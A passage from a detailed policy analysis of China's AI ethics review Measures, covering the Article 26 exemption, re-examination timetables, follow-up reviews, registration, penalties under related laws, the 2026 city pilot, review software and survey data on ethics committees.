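On a strict reading of the exemption, most of the category still needs expert re-examination, because none of the filing rules expressly makes ethics a condition. The text allows both readings, but MIIT presents the exemption as a real reduction in companies' burden, so a province that follows MIIT will probably prefer the loose reading.

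The exemption covers fewer projects under the other two entries on the list. A delivery robot or a program that ranks patients is not normally a recommendation, deep-synthesis or generative AI service. However, the recommendation rules cover scheduling and decision-making algorithms, so a platform that assigns delivery riders could try to use the exemption.

Registered applications pose a separate difficulty because they call a model that already has a filing, usually through an online connection to the model's developer. If the chatbot company builds on another firm's model, the original filing dealt with the model in general and cannot have covered a memory function and a nightly reminder that the company added later. The local office might examine these features when it registers the application, and the exemption should apply only if it does.

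### Must a company prove its ethics review when it files?

No article in Geopolitechs's own translation of the Measures requires companies "to submit proof of ethical review during algorithm filing", although Geopolitechs claims that the new system does. The recommendation rules do not explicitly require an ethics approval either. The provider files its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text to be made public. The CAC's announcement also does not mention ethics review.

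The claim may reflect what happens in practice. A self-assessment can describe the company's ethics arrangements, and Zhong Lun reported that having a working ethics committee had become an important factor in algorithm registration. Regulators can also request documents that the published rules do not list. A company can therefore expect questions about its ethics committee and would be sensible to have the committee's decision ready. These practices do not amount to a general legal duty to attach an approval for each project.

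If proof of review did become compulsory, it would strengthen the case for the exemption. But the regulator would then treat an approval from the company's own committee as settling the ethical question, and the company could skip the outside experts whose job is to check that approval.

### The case for the exemption and the case against it

The one reason MIIT's explanation gives for Article 26 is that it effectively reduces the compliance burden on companies. This has some merit, because a company with a new chatbot may already face a safety assessment, a filing and a committee review, and an expert panel would add a fourth examination of similar documents. The internet regulator is also an official body with more power over a large company than a five-member expert panel has.

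The objection to the exemption is that a filing mostly covers different issues from an expert re-examination. For generative AI, the filing assessment relies heavily on tests of what the model writes. The technical document that regulators began using in 2024 lists 31 risks, including content against "core socialist values", discrimination and harm to other people's health. The test sample must include at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

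Such a test would catch a chatbot that encourages suicide. It would be much less likely to catch one that gives 1,000 kind and harmless answers and, over six months, persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his friends. An ethics panel could ask whether the memory function and the nightly reminder encourage dependence, and whether the company earns more when users cannot stop. The safety assessment for companion services addresses some of this, so the objection is weaker there than for general chatbots. Even so, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the companion rules need an earlier risk assessment, and that users' mental condition should be considered in determining who is vulnerable.

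赵 treats the results of an ethics review and a safety assessment as separate grounds for regulatory action. If he is right, one cannot simply replace the other. Under a better exemption, the regulator would confirm in writing which of the six questions its own process covered, and the company could skip the panel only on those. The panel would need much less than 30 days to review the rest.

### Does the review protect the political order?

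In CSET's view of the draft, ethics review partly protects the "Communist Party-led social order". The official accounts differ. Xinhua stressed human well-being, fairness and controllability when it announced the Measures. In its report on MIIT's pilot programme, it named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of growing risks.

The best evidence for CSET's reading is the entry on systems that can mobilise opinion and steer social consciousness, which covers influence over society even when no one is deceived or hurt. In a one-party state that censors political speech, a committee would see a program able to organise protests as a political risk, and it could treat this as a risk to public order under Article 2.

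But this reading fits the rest of the measures less well. The other two entries on the list concern people's bodies, minds and safety, and none of the six questions in Article 15 mentions the Party or social stability.

Article 26 is also hard to explain if the main purpose of re-examination is political control, because on the looser reading it exempts the most influential public services from it. The article makes more sense if the state relies on the internet regulator for political control. The companion rules support this explanation. Latham & Watkins' summary of the content they ban puts threats to national security, subversion and separatism first, before self-harm and emotional dependence. CSET's description is therefore fair for one entry on the re-examination list but exaggerates the political role of ethics review as a whole.

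### A timetable for the companion chatbot

The following dates are hypothetical. They are based on the assumptions that the chatbot is on the re-examination list, the committee and the panel take all the time allowed, and the company forwards its papers on the day it receives them.

| Step | With re-examination | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts the application | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
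| Committee completes its review | 31 March: first opinion | 31 March: final decision |
| Zhejiang receives the application for re-examination | 31 March | Not needed |
| Panel's opinion reaches the company | 30 April | Not needed |
| Committee decides and work can begin | 30 April | 31 March |

The exemption saves at most 30 days of panel review. The full re-examination process may take longer, because the Measures set no deadline for the company to apply to the province or for the committee to act on the panel's reply. The Measures also do not reconcile the panel's timeline with Article 16, which normally requires the committee to decide within 30 days of acceptance. Because the panel alone may take 30 days, the committee would have to extend its deadline.

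The company must complete its safety assessment and any necessary filing on either path, so these steps do not affect the difference in time. One month is a modest saving for a product that takes a year to build. The company may care more about keeping its plans from outside experts and avoiding a second review that could reject the project.

In a public emergency, the whole process must fit within three days. Suppose a team wants to use software that decides by itself where to send rescue robots after an earthquake, and its committee accepts the application at 8 a.m. on a Monday. Under Article 27, the first review should generally end within 36 hours, by 8 p.m. on Tuesday. The 72-hour limit in the 2023 Ethics Measures includes the re-examination, so the panel has until 8 a.m. on Thursday. A province that starts looking for five qualified experts on Tuesday evening will probably miss that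 deadline, so it needs a list of experts who have already agreed to serve.

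## After approval: follow-up, reporting and penalties

Under Article 17 of the Measures, the committee or service centre that approved a project must check it again, generally at least every 12 months. Article 25 shortens the interval to six months for projects on the re-examination list. The six-month interval also applies to projects that skip the expert panel under Article 26, because they remain on the list.

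### What a follow-up review examines

The Measures leave the content of these reviews to Article 19 of the 2023 Ethics Measures. According to CSET's translation, reviewers examine how the team has carried out or adjusted its plan, whether its risk controls are in place, and whether the risks may have changed. They can also require the project leader to supply documents.

A follow-up review can test a project better than the first review because the team has results to show. If the company with the companion chatbot had promised to shorten its heaviest users' sessions, the committee could ask how many users reached the limit, how many sessions the software shortened, and whether those users then spent less time with the chatbot.

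The word "generally" leaves some room for longer intervals. Article 20 also lets committees decide how often to follow up on projects under the simplified procedure, so a university might wait two years between checks on a program that ranks repair requests.

Neither text specifies when follow-up reviews end. The Measures cover research and development, so a committee could end them when the product is finished, which is when most users start using it. If the company keeps developing the chatbot after launch, the project arguably continues. A careful committee would specify in its approval when the reviews end.

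Many organisations were poorly prepared for this work when the Measures appeared. In *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (2026), 夏, 王 and 葛 surveyed 313 Chinese organisations and found that their systems for monitoring ethical risks over time were inadequate. Companies in particular needed to get better at managing ethics.

### Models that change every two weeks

Article 17 requires the project leader to notice changes in a project's risks and report them promptly, without waiting for the next scheduled review. Under Article 20 of the 2023 Ethics Measures, the cause may be a change to the plan or in the "external environment". The committee then weighs the risks and benefits, advises whether to continue or pause, and reviews the project again if necessary. After a major change in risk, a listed project must undergo both a new review and a new expert re-examination.

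The external environment matters a great deal for products built on another company's model. If the supplier replaces that model, a chatbot built on it may become more persuasive even though the chatbot's developer has not changed its own code or plan. The project leader would have to report the replacement if it changed the risks.

The rules require a new review only when the risk changes, so many updates do not need one because they only fix errors or make the software faster. A company that updates its model every two weeks releases 26 versions between annual reviews, or 13 between six-monthly ones. It could not seek a full review for each, since a decision may take 30 days and two more versions would be ready by then.

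But neither text defines a change in risk or explains when one is "major", and the project leader is again the first to judge. Gradual change is especially easy to miss. Suppose people use the chatbot for an average of 60 minutes a day, and each update raises this by 1%. No single update looks important, but after 26 of them the average is about 78 minutes.

A committee could deal with this by approving a procedure for updates along with the original plan. The company would run the same tests before every release and compare the results with those of the approved version. It might have to report any new function or group of users, and any rise of more than 10% in the share of people who talk to the chatbot for over three hours a day. Updates within those limits could go ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get planned changes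 authorised in advance. The Measures neither forbid nor require a Chinese committee to do the same.

Geopolitechs compares the continuing supervision in the Measures to that of pharmaceuticals and medical research. Approval is provisional in both cases, but a drug has the same chemical composition a year after approval, while a chatbot may by then run on a different model. Without a procedure for updates, an annual review is therefore a weaker safeguard for a chatbot than for a drug.

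### The power to stop a project

Article 17 allows the committee or service centre to suspend or terminate a project "when necessary", but does not define the term. The power is valuable because the committee can act before anyone has broken a law. If a follow-up review showed that the chatbot's heaviest users were becoming more isolated, the committee could suspend work on the memory function while the company investigated.

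Article 17 refers to stopping the "science and technology activity", which would cover further training and testing, but its effect on a product already on sale is less clear. The article does not expressly allow the committee to withdraw a finished product from the market, so that decision would probably fall to the company's managers or a regulator.

An in-house committee will also find it harder to stop a project than to refuse one. By the first follow-up review, the company may have hired staff, signed contracts and gained paying customers. A company that uses a service centre might switch centres after an unfavourable follow-up review, and neither text addresses this. The new centre should at least ask for the old centre's file.

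### Registration and annual reports

Article 30 of the Measures adopts the reporting duties in Articles 43 to 45 of the 2023 Ethics Measures. Organisations file everything on the national science and technology ethics registration platform, which MOST is responsible for building.

| What the organisation files | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Its ethics committee | Within 30 days of setting it up | Members, charter and working rules |
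| Each project on the re-examination list | Within 30 days of approval | Plan, and the results of the review and re-examination |
| Annual reports | By 31 March | The committee's work in the previous year, and progress on listed projects |

The organisation must also update the first two entries when their details change. Service centres must register and file annual reports on their work. MOST then shares the information with the other departments.

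In the hypothetical timetable for the companion chatbot, the committee approved the project on 30 April 2027. The company would have to register the project by 30 May. The first follow-up review would generally be due by the end of October, and the company's first annual report on the project would be due by 31 March 2028.

Ordinary projects do not need individual entries on the platform. The authorities may learn about them from a committee's annual report, but the rules do not specify how detailed that report must be. A company with no committee and no listed project has nothing to register, so if it wrongly decides that its chatbot is not on the list, the mistake will not show up on the platform.

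The August 2025 draft named a different website, the public service platform of the national science and technology information system, according to CSET's translation. The change is smaller than the names suggest, because the November 2023 user manual for the ethics platform, written by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, has users log in to that public service platform and open the ethics section from there.

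According to the manual, a researcher enters a listed project in the system, the committee adds the results of the review and the re-examination, and an administrator at the organisation checks the entry and submits it to MOST. Officials can search the entries by project name, leader, status or use of public money, and open the plan and the review results.

### What the public can see

The manual describes password-protected accounts for officials, organisations, committees and researchers, but no public view. The platform may have changed since 2023, but the Measures do not require anyone to publish the register, the annual reports or individual decisions. Article 3 of the 2023 Ethics Measures requires reviews to be transparent and asks for the review system and procedures to be published. A user of the chatbot might therefore be able to find out how the company's committee works, but not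 whether it approved the chatbot or on what conditions.

The internet regulator is more open about its own filings and regularly publishes lists of the generative AI services that have completed them. Companies have good reason to keep their full ethics applications secret, but not the names of registered committees or the number of projects each one approved, refused or stopped. Publishing these figures would show outsiders whether a committee had ever refused a project.

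### Who supervises whom

Article 29 divides supervision by subject, sector and territory.

| Body | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| MOST | Coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences |
| MIIT, with other departments | Leads on AI ethics and coordinates emergency reviews |
| Sector ministries | Supervise AI ethics reviews in their own industries and institutions |
| Provincial departments | Supervise AI ethics reviews in their provinces |

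These responsibilities overlap. For example, a private hospital in Zhejiang that develops a program to rank emergency patients falls under both the health sector and the province. Article 35 gives precedence to a ministry's special rules for its own sector if they are consistent with the spirit of the Measures, but the Measures contain no rule for which office should act first when both could.

If an authority suspects that an organisation has broken the rules, the department directly above the organisation investigates under Article 49 of the 2023 Ethics Measures. A private company usually has no such department, so the provincial science and technology department investigates instead. But the province may have chosen a different department, such as the one for industry, to supervise AI ethics. The officials who know the chatbot project best may therefore have to hand the case to colleagues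 who have never seen the project. For projects with government funding, the body that manages the funding organises the investigation.

### Complaints and internal investigations

Article 31 of the Measures requires organisations, ministries and provincial departments to maintain channels for reporting violations. Under Article 46 of the 2023 text, anyone may complain to the organisation or to the authorities. An engineer who knows that her employer never applied for a review can therefore report this directly to the provincial department.

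Neither text sets a deadline for a reply or protects people from retaliation for reporting violations. Article 15 of China's Cybersecurity Law does require departments to keep information about whistleblowers secret and protect their rights (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). But it covers reports of acts that endanger cybersecurity, and a missing ethics review would not normally count as such an act.

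Organisations are mainly responsible for investigating violations by their own staff, and must act promptly and on their own initiative. This works reasonably well if one researcher has hidden a project from the committee, because the organisation has the documents and a reason to act, but it would be useless if managers had told the researcher to hide it. The 2023 text therefore assigns cases to an outside department when the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion. However, whether anyone suspects the leaders may depend on the organisation's own first inquiry.

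### Penalties under four other laws

Because the Measures set no fines of their own, Article 32 refers to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Science and Technology Progress Law and other legislation. The draft named only the Science and Technology Progress Law. The final version of the article applies to people who do ethics work as well as to developers, so it covers service centre staff who approve a project based on documents they know to be false.

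The Measures probably contain no fines because of their low legal rank. Under China's Administrative Penalties Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create penalties. If the Measures rank below departmental rules, as seems likely, the ministries could not have included a fine. Article 47 of the 2023 Ethics Measures also leaves the punishment of violations to other laws.

The Science and Technology Progress Law most closely fits a skipped review. In China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), Article 103 requires organisations to carry out ethics reviews. Article 113 punishes breaches of the "relevant management rules" for research, which naturally describes skipping a review. It does not provide for fines, but the authorities must order the organisation to correct the breach, and may also issue a warning or public reprimand,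 recover public money and end publicly funded work. In serious cases, they ban the organisation from publicly funded research for a period.

Article 112 is harsher. It allows the authorities to stop research that endangers the public interest or human health, or that compromises scientific ethics, and to confiscate illegal gains. A missing review is probably not enough by itself to trigger these penalties, since a harmless project without approval has broken a procedure but may not have compromised ethics. The article also provides for a fine for falsifying research results, but doesn't state the amount. This could apply to a team that invented the test results in its application.

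The other three laws allow larger fines but mostly punish different conduct. Article 28 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires data processing and new data technology to conform to social morals and ethics. But the fines in Article 45 apply only to breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, which concern security systems, incidents and risk assessments.

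The Cybersecurity Law has a similar gap. Its new Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI but places no duty on companies. The Library of Congress notes that the same amendment increased fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties. A company that skipped its ethics review would face those fines only if it had also breached a cybersecurity duty, such as protecting its network or removing prohibited content.

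An AI company's largest fine could come under the Personal Information Protection Law. The law requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes sensitive personal information or uses personal information for automated decisions, and to keep the report for at least three years (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). This assessment is separate from an ethics review, but a company that skipped one may well have skipped the other. The chatbot company would need the assessment because it stores its users' confessions, some of which will concern their health.

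According to Prighter's *Chapter VII (Art. 66 - 71)*, an organisation that neglects its duties under this law first receives a warning and an order to correct the problem, and loses any illegal gains. If it refuses to comply, it faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases, Article 66 allows a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

| Law | Does it punish a skipped ethics review in itself? | Fines for an organisation |
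|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Progress Law | Yes, most likely under Article 113 | None in Article 113; no stated amount for falsified results |
| Data Security Law | No | RMB 50,000 to 2 million for security failures; up to 10 million if they endanger core national data |
| Cybersecurity Law | No | RMB 10,000 to 10 million for security failures |
| Personal Information Protection Law | No, but it punishes a missing impact assessment | Up to RMB 1 million; in serious cases up to 50 million or 5% of turnover |

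If the chatbot company had skipped only the ethics review, it would therefore probably receive an order to correct the violation and perhaps a public reprimand. The three laws the ministries added to Article 32 make the penalties for this violation look more severe than they are.

The available penalties also affect organisations unequally. A university laboratory that depends on state grants could lose that income for several years, and the authorities can enter serious violators in a national database of research dishonesty. A private company that takes no public money has much less to lose under Article 113. Questions about its ethics committee during algorithm registration may give such a company a stronger incentive to comply than any penalty.

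### Enforcement so far

Neither MIIT's explanation nor the commentaries by Geopolitechs and Concordia AI mention an authority punishing anyone for a missing or forged AI ethics review, although the 2023 Ethics Measures had been in force for more than two years by then. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because a local department may have issued a warning without publicizing it.

The authorities do punish AI companies for other violations. In *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), 金 describes a Beijing company's app with a feature for uploading AI avatars. The app ran in the background and recorded which other programs users installed or deleted, and the avatar feature required storage access it did not need. The internet regulator ordered the company to correct this, warned it and fined it under the data laws. The case concerned excessive data collection, and 金 does not mention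 an ethics review.

China's best-known case of a forged ethics review comes from medicine. In 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him RMB 3 million. His team had forged ethics review papers, but the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. Developing software does not normally require a professional licence, so prosecutors could not use an equivalent charge against the chatbot company.

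## The 2026 city pilot, standards and support services

Private companies risk little by skipping an ethics review, so compliance depends largely on whether organisations find reviews manageable. Chapter 2 of the Measures (Articles 4 to 8) addresses this, and is why the title includes the word "services". From June to November 2026, MIIT piloted reviews and services together in selected cities.

### What Chapter 2 offers

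In the Chinese text from the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Article 4 calls for a system of standards at every level, from international to association standards. It encourages universities, hospitals and companies to help write and test them. Article 5 lists services for risk monitoring and early warning, testing, certification and advice, with more support for small firms that need a review. Article 6 covers technology, including shared datasets for ethics review and tools for assessing and auditing risks. Articles 7 and 8 cover public education, training and careers in AI ethics.

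None of the five articles names a responsible body, so a start-up that gets no help has no obvious office to complain to. The articles also set no deadlines and provide no money.

Shared datasets could be especially useful to a small firm. The hypothetical chatbot company could use a public set of simulated conversations to test whether its chatbot encourages lonely users to avoid their friends. Collecting real conversations would take longer and intrude on people's privacy. But a company could also train its chatbot on the public conversations, which could improve its test results without making it any safer. Article 6 calls for the "orderly" opening of datasets, which could allow part of a test to be kept secret, though the article does not mention this.

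The same article protects intellectual property in review technology. This gives companies a reason to develop audit tools, but small firms may then have to pay for them.

Articles 5 and 9 both mention certification. Article 9 encourages "qualified" organisations to carry out certification of AI ethics management. The Chinese could refer to the auditors who issue certificates or to the organisations that obtain them, though *you zizhi* ("holding qualifications") fits auditors slightly better.

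A management certificate shows that an organisation has rules and follows them. An auditor might pick ten of the committee's files and check that each contains a vote and a declaration of conflicts of interest. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, already works this way for AI management in general. The chatbot company could pass such an audit even if its product made users dependent, because the auditor examines the committee's work and not the chatbot.

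### Why MIIT combined support with review

MIIT says companies need the support because they lack technical means, standards and tools. Offering it alongside review makes sense, because a committee can't usefully demand a test that nobody in the company knows how to run.

A drawback of the combination is that MIIT, the ministry that leads on AI ethics, also has an interest in seeing products succeed. It is responsible for the growth of the AI industry, and Article 6 calls for promoting products that meet ethical standards.

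### How MIIT set up the pilot

SESEC reports that MIIT's general office issued the notice on 9 May 2026. Its aim, according to Xinhua's Chinese report, is to put the Measures into practice first in some cities. The Measures apply throughout mainland China, so the pilot does not delay the review requirement for laboratories outside those cities.

The pilot added local organisation, practical help and closer monitoring. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes it as "requiring companies and research institutions to conduct ethics reviews", but that duty comes from the Measures.

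Xinhua reported that only provincial-level regions with a national pilot zone for AI innovation and application could take part. By the end of 2022, MIIT had approved eleven such zones in ten provincial-level regions. Ten of the zones were in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Wuhan, Nanjing and Changsha, and Jinan and Qingdao shared the other. Each region could nominate one or two cities, though Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin presumably nominated themselves. If the list of zones has not grown and every region took part, the pilot had between 10 and 17 cities.

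The zones exist to promote the AI industry, so they have many companies and specialists. A procedure that works in Shenzhen may be much harder to run in a province where few people could sit on an expert panel.

Provinces had to submit their nominations and plans by 20 May, eleven days after the notice. The work ran from 1 June to 30 November and had four parts:

- Provinces refined their review rules, and cities arranged for their departments to work together.
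- Organisations set up ethics committees, and the authorities set up service centres for those without one.
- Cities tried out ordinary reviews and expert re-examinations, and turned what worked into standards.
- Central, provincial and municipal authorities built a network for sharing information and warning each other of risks.

The notice set out plans, so it doesn't show how much each city did. Xinhua reports that the notice also provided for a national monitoring network, training materials and regular ethics courses to support the cities.

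MIIT was to check progress every month, keep track of the reviews and help with practical problems. At the end of the pilot, each city was to submit a summary report for evaluation. The best performers were to receive public recognition, promotion at major events, and preferential policies and funding.

### What six months could test

Each province had to hold at least three expert re-examinations and use the experience to help update the re-examination list. The pilot's 183 days should have been enough, since a listed project could go through both the first review and the re-examination in about 60 days. But a city that first had to set up a committee or find experts would have had much less time.

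A province cannot learn much from three cases on its own. If panels reject one committee opinion in ten, a province with three cases has a 73% chance of seeing no rejections, and might conclude that re-examination is a formality. With 30 cases from ten provinces, that chance falls to about 4%. The exercise would therefore be much more useful if MIIT pooled the cases and published them together.

The choice of cases matters too. A province that re-examined three companion chatbots would learn nothing about how to judge an autonomous robot.

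The pilot was also too short to test follow-up reviews, unless a committee chose to do one early. A listed project approved on the first day, 1 June, would generally need its first follow-up by 1 December, the day after the pilot ended. Ordinary projects have a year before their first follow-up is due.

Rewarding cities for their performance also creates a problem because the cities write their own reports. One city might hold 40 quick reviews and approve every project, while another holds 12 and sends five projects back for serious changes. The first would look better if judged by activity alone. SESEC's account of the notice includes no target for the quality of reviews, so MIIT would need to read a sample of the files to compare how well the two cities review projects.

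The planned database of risk cases might be the most useful product. The criteria in Article 15 leave "reasonable" undefined, and past decisions could gradually show what it means in practice. For example, an entry might record that a committee accepted a three-hour warning threshold for a companion chatbot after seeing tests on 200 users, and that another refused the same threshold because the company had tested only its own staff. Applicants could then see what evidence persuades reviewers. SESEC does not mention whether companies will have access. If only officials can read the database, it will help them spot risks but do little to make decisions predictable.

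### Reviews, centres and tools by late 2026

Vice minister Xin Guobin said on 26 August, not quite halfway through the pilot, that several cities were carrying out reviews. *Chengdu Business Daily*'s *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) reports precise figures for the country's computing capacity from the same press conference, but does not name the pilot cities or give the number of reviews. Xin's statement is evidence that work had begun, but it does not show what the committees decided.

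The pilot ended on 30 November, and a national evaluation isn't possible until the cities report. City governments may already have published their own figures, but the national accounts from May and August don't identify the cities, which makes local results harder to collect and compare.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) planned to speed up work on a service centre for AI ethics review in the second half of 2026, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). MLex bases this on a presentation by Bi Chunli, deputy head of CAICT's technology ethics research centre. As of August, the service centre was still in preparation.

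CAICT led the drafting of the new industry standard on AI risk management, so its staff should know how to apply it, which is useful to a company that wants a competent review. But the same institute could then write a standard, advise a company on meeting it and judge whether the company has met it. Reviewers who helped write the standard may also be slow to notice what it leaves out.

Some support for companies covers matters other than ethics review. Mosu Space, a business park for AI firms in Shanghai, has been trying out the city's first walk-in compliance centre for large models, according to Kankan News's *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026). The centre advises companies on topics from data security to algorithm filing. Small firms would benefit if such centres also explained the ethics application, since many of the documents overlap.

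### Software that helps ethics committees

The clearest example of the technology that Article 6 encourages is "Mirror", a program from Fudan University in Shanghai. It reads a research application, checks for missing documents, points out ethical risks and drafts a review report. Fudan's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the second version, which the university launched in July at the World AI Conference. This version focuses on medical AI, partly in response to the Measures. Fudan and a national medical AI base led by the university's Zhongshan Hospital already use it.

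The program runs on a language model that its developers trained with guidelines, rules and feedback from experts. Institutions can install it on their own computers, so an applicant's confidential information can stay within the institution. So far the developers have calibrated it only for fundamental research and medical AI. It would therefore be better suited to the hospital program that ranks emergency patients than to the companion chatbot.

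Fudan presents the program as an assistant that does not replace the committee, but a busy member may still sign a fluent draft with little checking. The announcement includes no error rates, which would be fairly easy to measure. The developers could run the program on 50 old applications in which experienced reviewers had found 100 problems, then count how many it missed and how many it reported that did not exist. It would be worth counting problems visible in the text separately from those that a reviewer found only by questioning the team, because the program will probably do worse on the second kind.

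Applicants could use similar software to rewrite a plan until it triggers no warnings. This would improve the documents and sometimes the projects. But a team could also learn which phrases avoid warnings and leave the chatbot unchanged.

The table compares the pilot's main targets with what these later accounts add.

| Target | Known from later accounts |
|---|---|
| One or two cities per province | Several cities at work by 26 August, without names |
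| New ethics committees and service centres | CAICT preparing a centre in August; no count for the cities |
| At least three expert re-examinations per province | No count in the August statement |
| More than five standards | No count for the pilot |
| Database of risk cases | No mention in the August statement |
| Technical tools | "Mirror" in use at two institutions, with no stated link to the pilot |

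### Turning practice into standards

The pilot's standards cover risk assessment and how to set up a committee. Cities were to organise companies and researchers to help draft and test the standards. They were also to try out certification of ethics management. A standard for committees could fix several weaknesses in the Measures. For example, it might set a minimum share of outside members or require a register that links each amendment to the original project.

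Six months is a very short time to develop a standard. In 2021 China's leadership set a goal of reducing the average time for a national standard to under 18 months. The pilot was therefore more likely to produce drafts, or group standards that an association can issue by itself. A few months of reviews may also provide too little experience to base a standard on, particularly when no project has yet reached its first follow-up.

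The companies that help draft these standards will later have to meet them. It makes sense to involve them because they know what is technically possible, but they also benefit from lenient rules. Patients, delivery riders and chatbot users have no comparable role in the pilot as SESEC describes it.

Official totals of AI standards are a poor measure of progress on ethics. Xin's August count of nearly 200 key standards covers the whole field. In Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the market regulator counts 78 international standards whose development China has led. Of these, 49 cover applications in particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The other 29 are general and include some on data governance and trustworthiness, which ethics reviewers could use. The regulator also mentions the proposed international guideline on generative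 AI, which covers deepfakes and "poisoning" (planting harmful material in a model's training data).

### Guidelines for medical imaging

Medicine already has more specific rules. On 28 August 2026, MOST announced guidelines for research on AI that analyses CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. The medical ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee wrote them. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) lists their six principles, five of which closely match the questions in Article 15. The sixth is respect for human autonomy, whereas Article 15 has accountability instead.

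The guidelines have a separate accountability rule that holds humans ultimately responsible. An AI result may not serve as the final diagnosis, and the doctor makes the final decision. Participants must give informed consent. A committee can check such rules more easily than it can decide whether a system is "controllable". For example, it can look at the screen the doctor will use and see whether the program files a diagnosis before anyone has confirmed it.

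As a side effect, this rule helps teams avoid expert re-examination by an outside panel, because a team that leaves every diagnosis to a doctor has a good argument that its program is not "highly autonomous". As with the nurses who confirm a program's rankings, skipping the panel is reasonable only if the doctor really examines the scan.

The guidelines also cover clinical application, which the Measures do not expressly mention. Their legal force is less certain, because Article 35 gives precedence to special rules from the responsible ministry, and a subcommittee of experts is not a ministry, even if MOST publishes its work. A committee's safest course would be to treat the guidelines as a more detailed way of addressing Article 15 and to keep following the procedure in the Measures.

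### The international action plan

MIIT has also begun to promote its approach abroad. In July 2026 it helped guide the release of an action plan on international AI ethics governance at the World AI Conference. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) places the plan within the framework of the UN's Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact. The plan calls on countries to govern AI ethics throughout a system's life, to sort risks by type and level, and to adapt their methods as the technology changes.

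The plan leaves each country to act according to its own conditions, so it creates no common review or mutual recognition of approvals. The measures summarised in Xinhua's Chinese-language report are mostly aims, although the report calls the plan both principled and practicable. Xin said in August that many countries had responded positively, but did not name any.

Two of MIIT's next steps would be useful inside China as well. The ministry plans to encourage developers to share tools for explaining models, protecting privacy and correcting bias, a goal similar to the aim of Article 6. It also wants the companies in an AI supply chain to clarify who is responsible for what. If a chatbot is built on another firm's model, a contract requiring two weeks' notice of any change to that model would help the ethics committee more than a general principle of shared responsibility.

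Another aim is cooperation with developing countries, which could spread the Chinese model of ethics committees if those countries have enough specialists to staff them.

### A national society for science ethics

Article 34 of the Measures allows scientific societies to write ethics review guidelines for their own fields. On 27 November 2026 China established a national society for science ethics, which the 2022 Opinions had called for more than four and a half years earlier. Its first president is Mei Hong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). The society plans to work on norms and standards, give professional advice and organise training.

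The society is a voluntary, non-profit association of researchers and institutions. It has its secretariat at Fudan and answers to the China Association for Science and Technology, one of the ten bodies that issued the Measures, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. The society has no power over research projects. Committees may ignore its guidelines, so its influence will depend on whether reviewers find them useful.

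*凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026) reports that Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the founding conference that science ethics has enough consensus but too little action. She argued that technology changes faster than the rules, and that ethical principles are hard to apply because they come without concrete measures. Jiang wants markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance, while the government takes charge of the most important prohibitions.

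The society could begin with the measures she finds missing. A guideline on companion chatbots might define heavy use, specify how long a trial should last and list the signs of dependence testers should look for. Engineers, psychologists and ethicists would have to agree on these, and few companies have all three on their own committee.

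## Whether ethics committees change AI projects

A guideline on companion chatbots will protect users only if a committee uses it to change or stop a project. The Measures rely on an organisation's own committee to do this, but there is little evidence that such committees can. The main Chinese survey counts committees but not their decisions, and the foreign research discussed here dates from before 2025 and is mostly about universities and hospitals.

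### How many Chinese organisations have a working committee

夏, 王 and 葛 ran their survey from May to July 2024, about half a year after the 2023 Ethics Measures took effect. They received 386 questionnaires and kept 313 after removing duplicates and responses from organisations that did not work in fields such as medicine and AI. Staff responsible for ethics answered for each organisation.

| Type of organisation | Surveyed | With an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
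|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | None |
| Universities | 99 | 86 (87%) | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (78%) | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19%) | 13 |

Only 4 of the 89 companies therefore had a committee of the minimum size.

The researchers sent the survey to organisations that had worked on national biomedical projects, so these were not typical AI companies. Ethics review is long established in biomedicine, and they should have been better prepared than most. However, 周, 孙 and 周 point out in a 2024 commentary that drug companies have less need for their own committee because hospitals review most of their research. They also describe ethics review at most companies in AI and similar new fields as almost non-existent.

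Despite the lack of committees, 84 of the 89 companies told 夏, 王 and 葛 that they actively assessed ethical risks, and 67 had some way of monitoring them, so at least 50 must have been monitoring risks without a committee. Engineers and lawyers can do this well, but they may belong to the team whose project they are judging. The respondents were also describing their own area of work, which probably made their answers more favourable.

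About 82% of the organisations had held training, but it was mostly lectures and the study of official documents, with little practice on real or simulated cases. More than 30% of the companies had never held any. A committee member who has only attended lectures will struggle to judge, for example, whether a hiring model's ratio of 0.70 is acceptable.

The published results contain no figures on workload, such as the number of applications per committee or the hours spent per application. MOST's registration platform should have a national count of committees, but the Measures do not require MOST to publish it.

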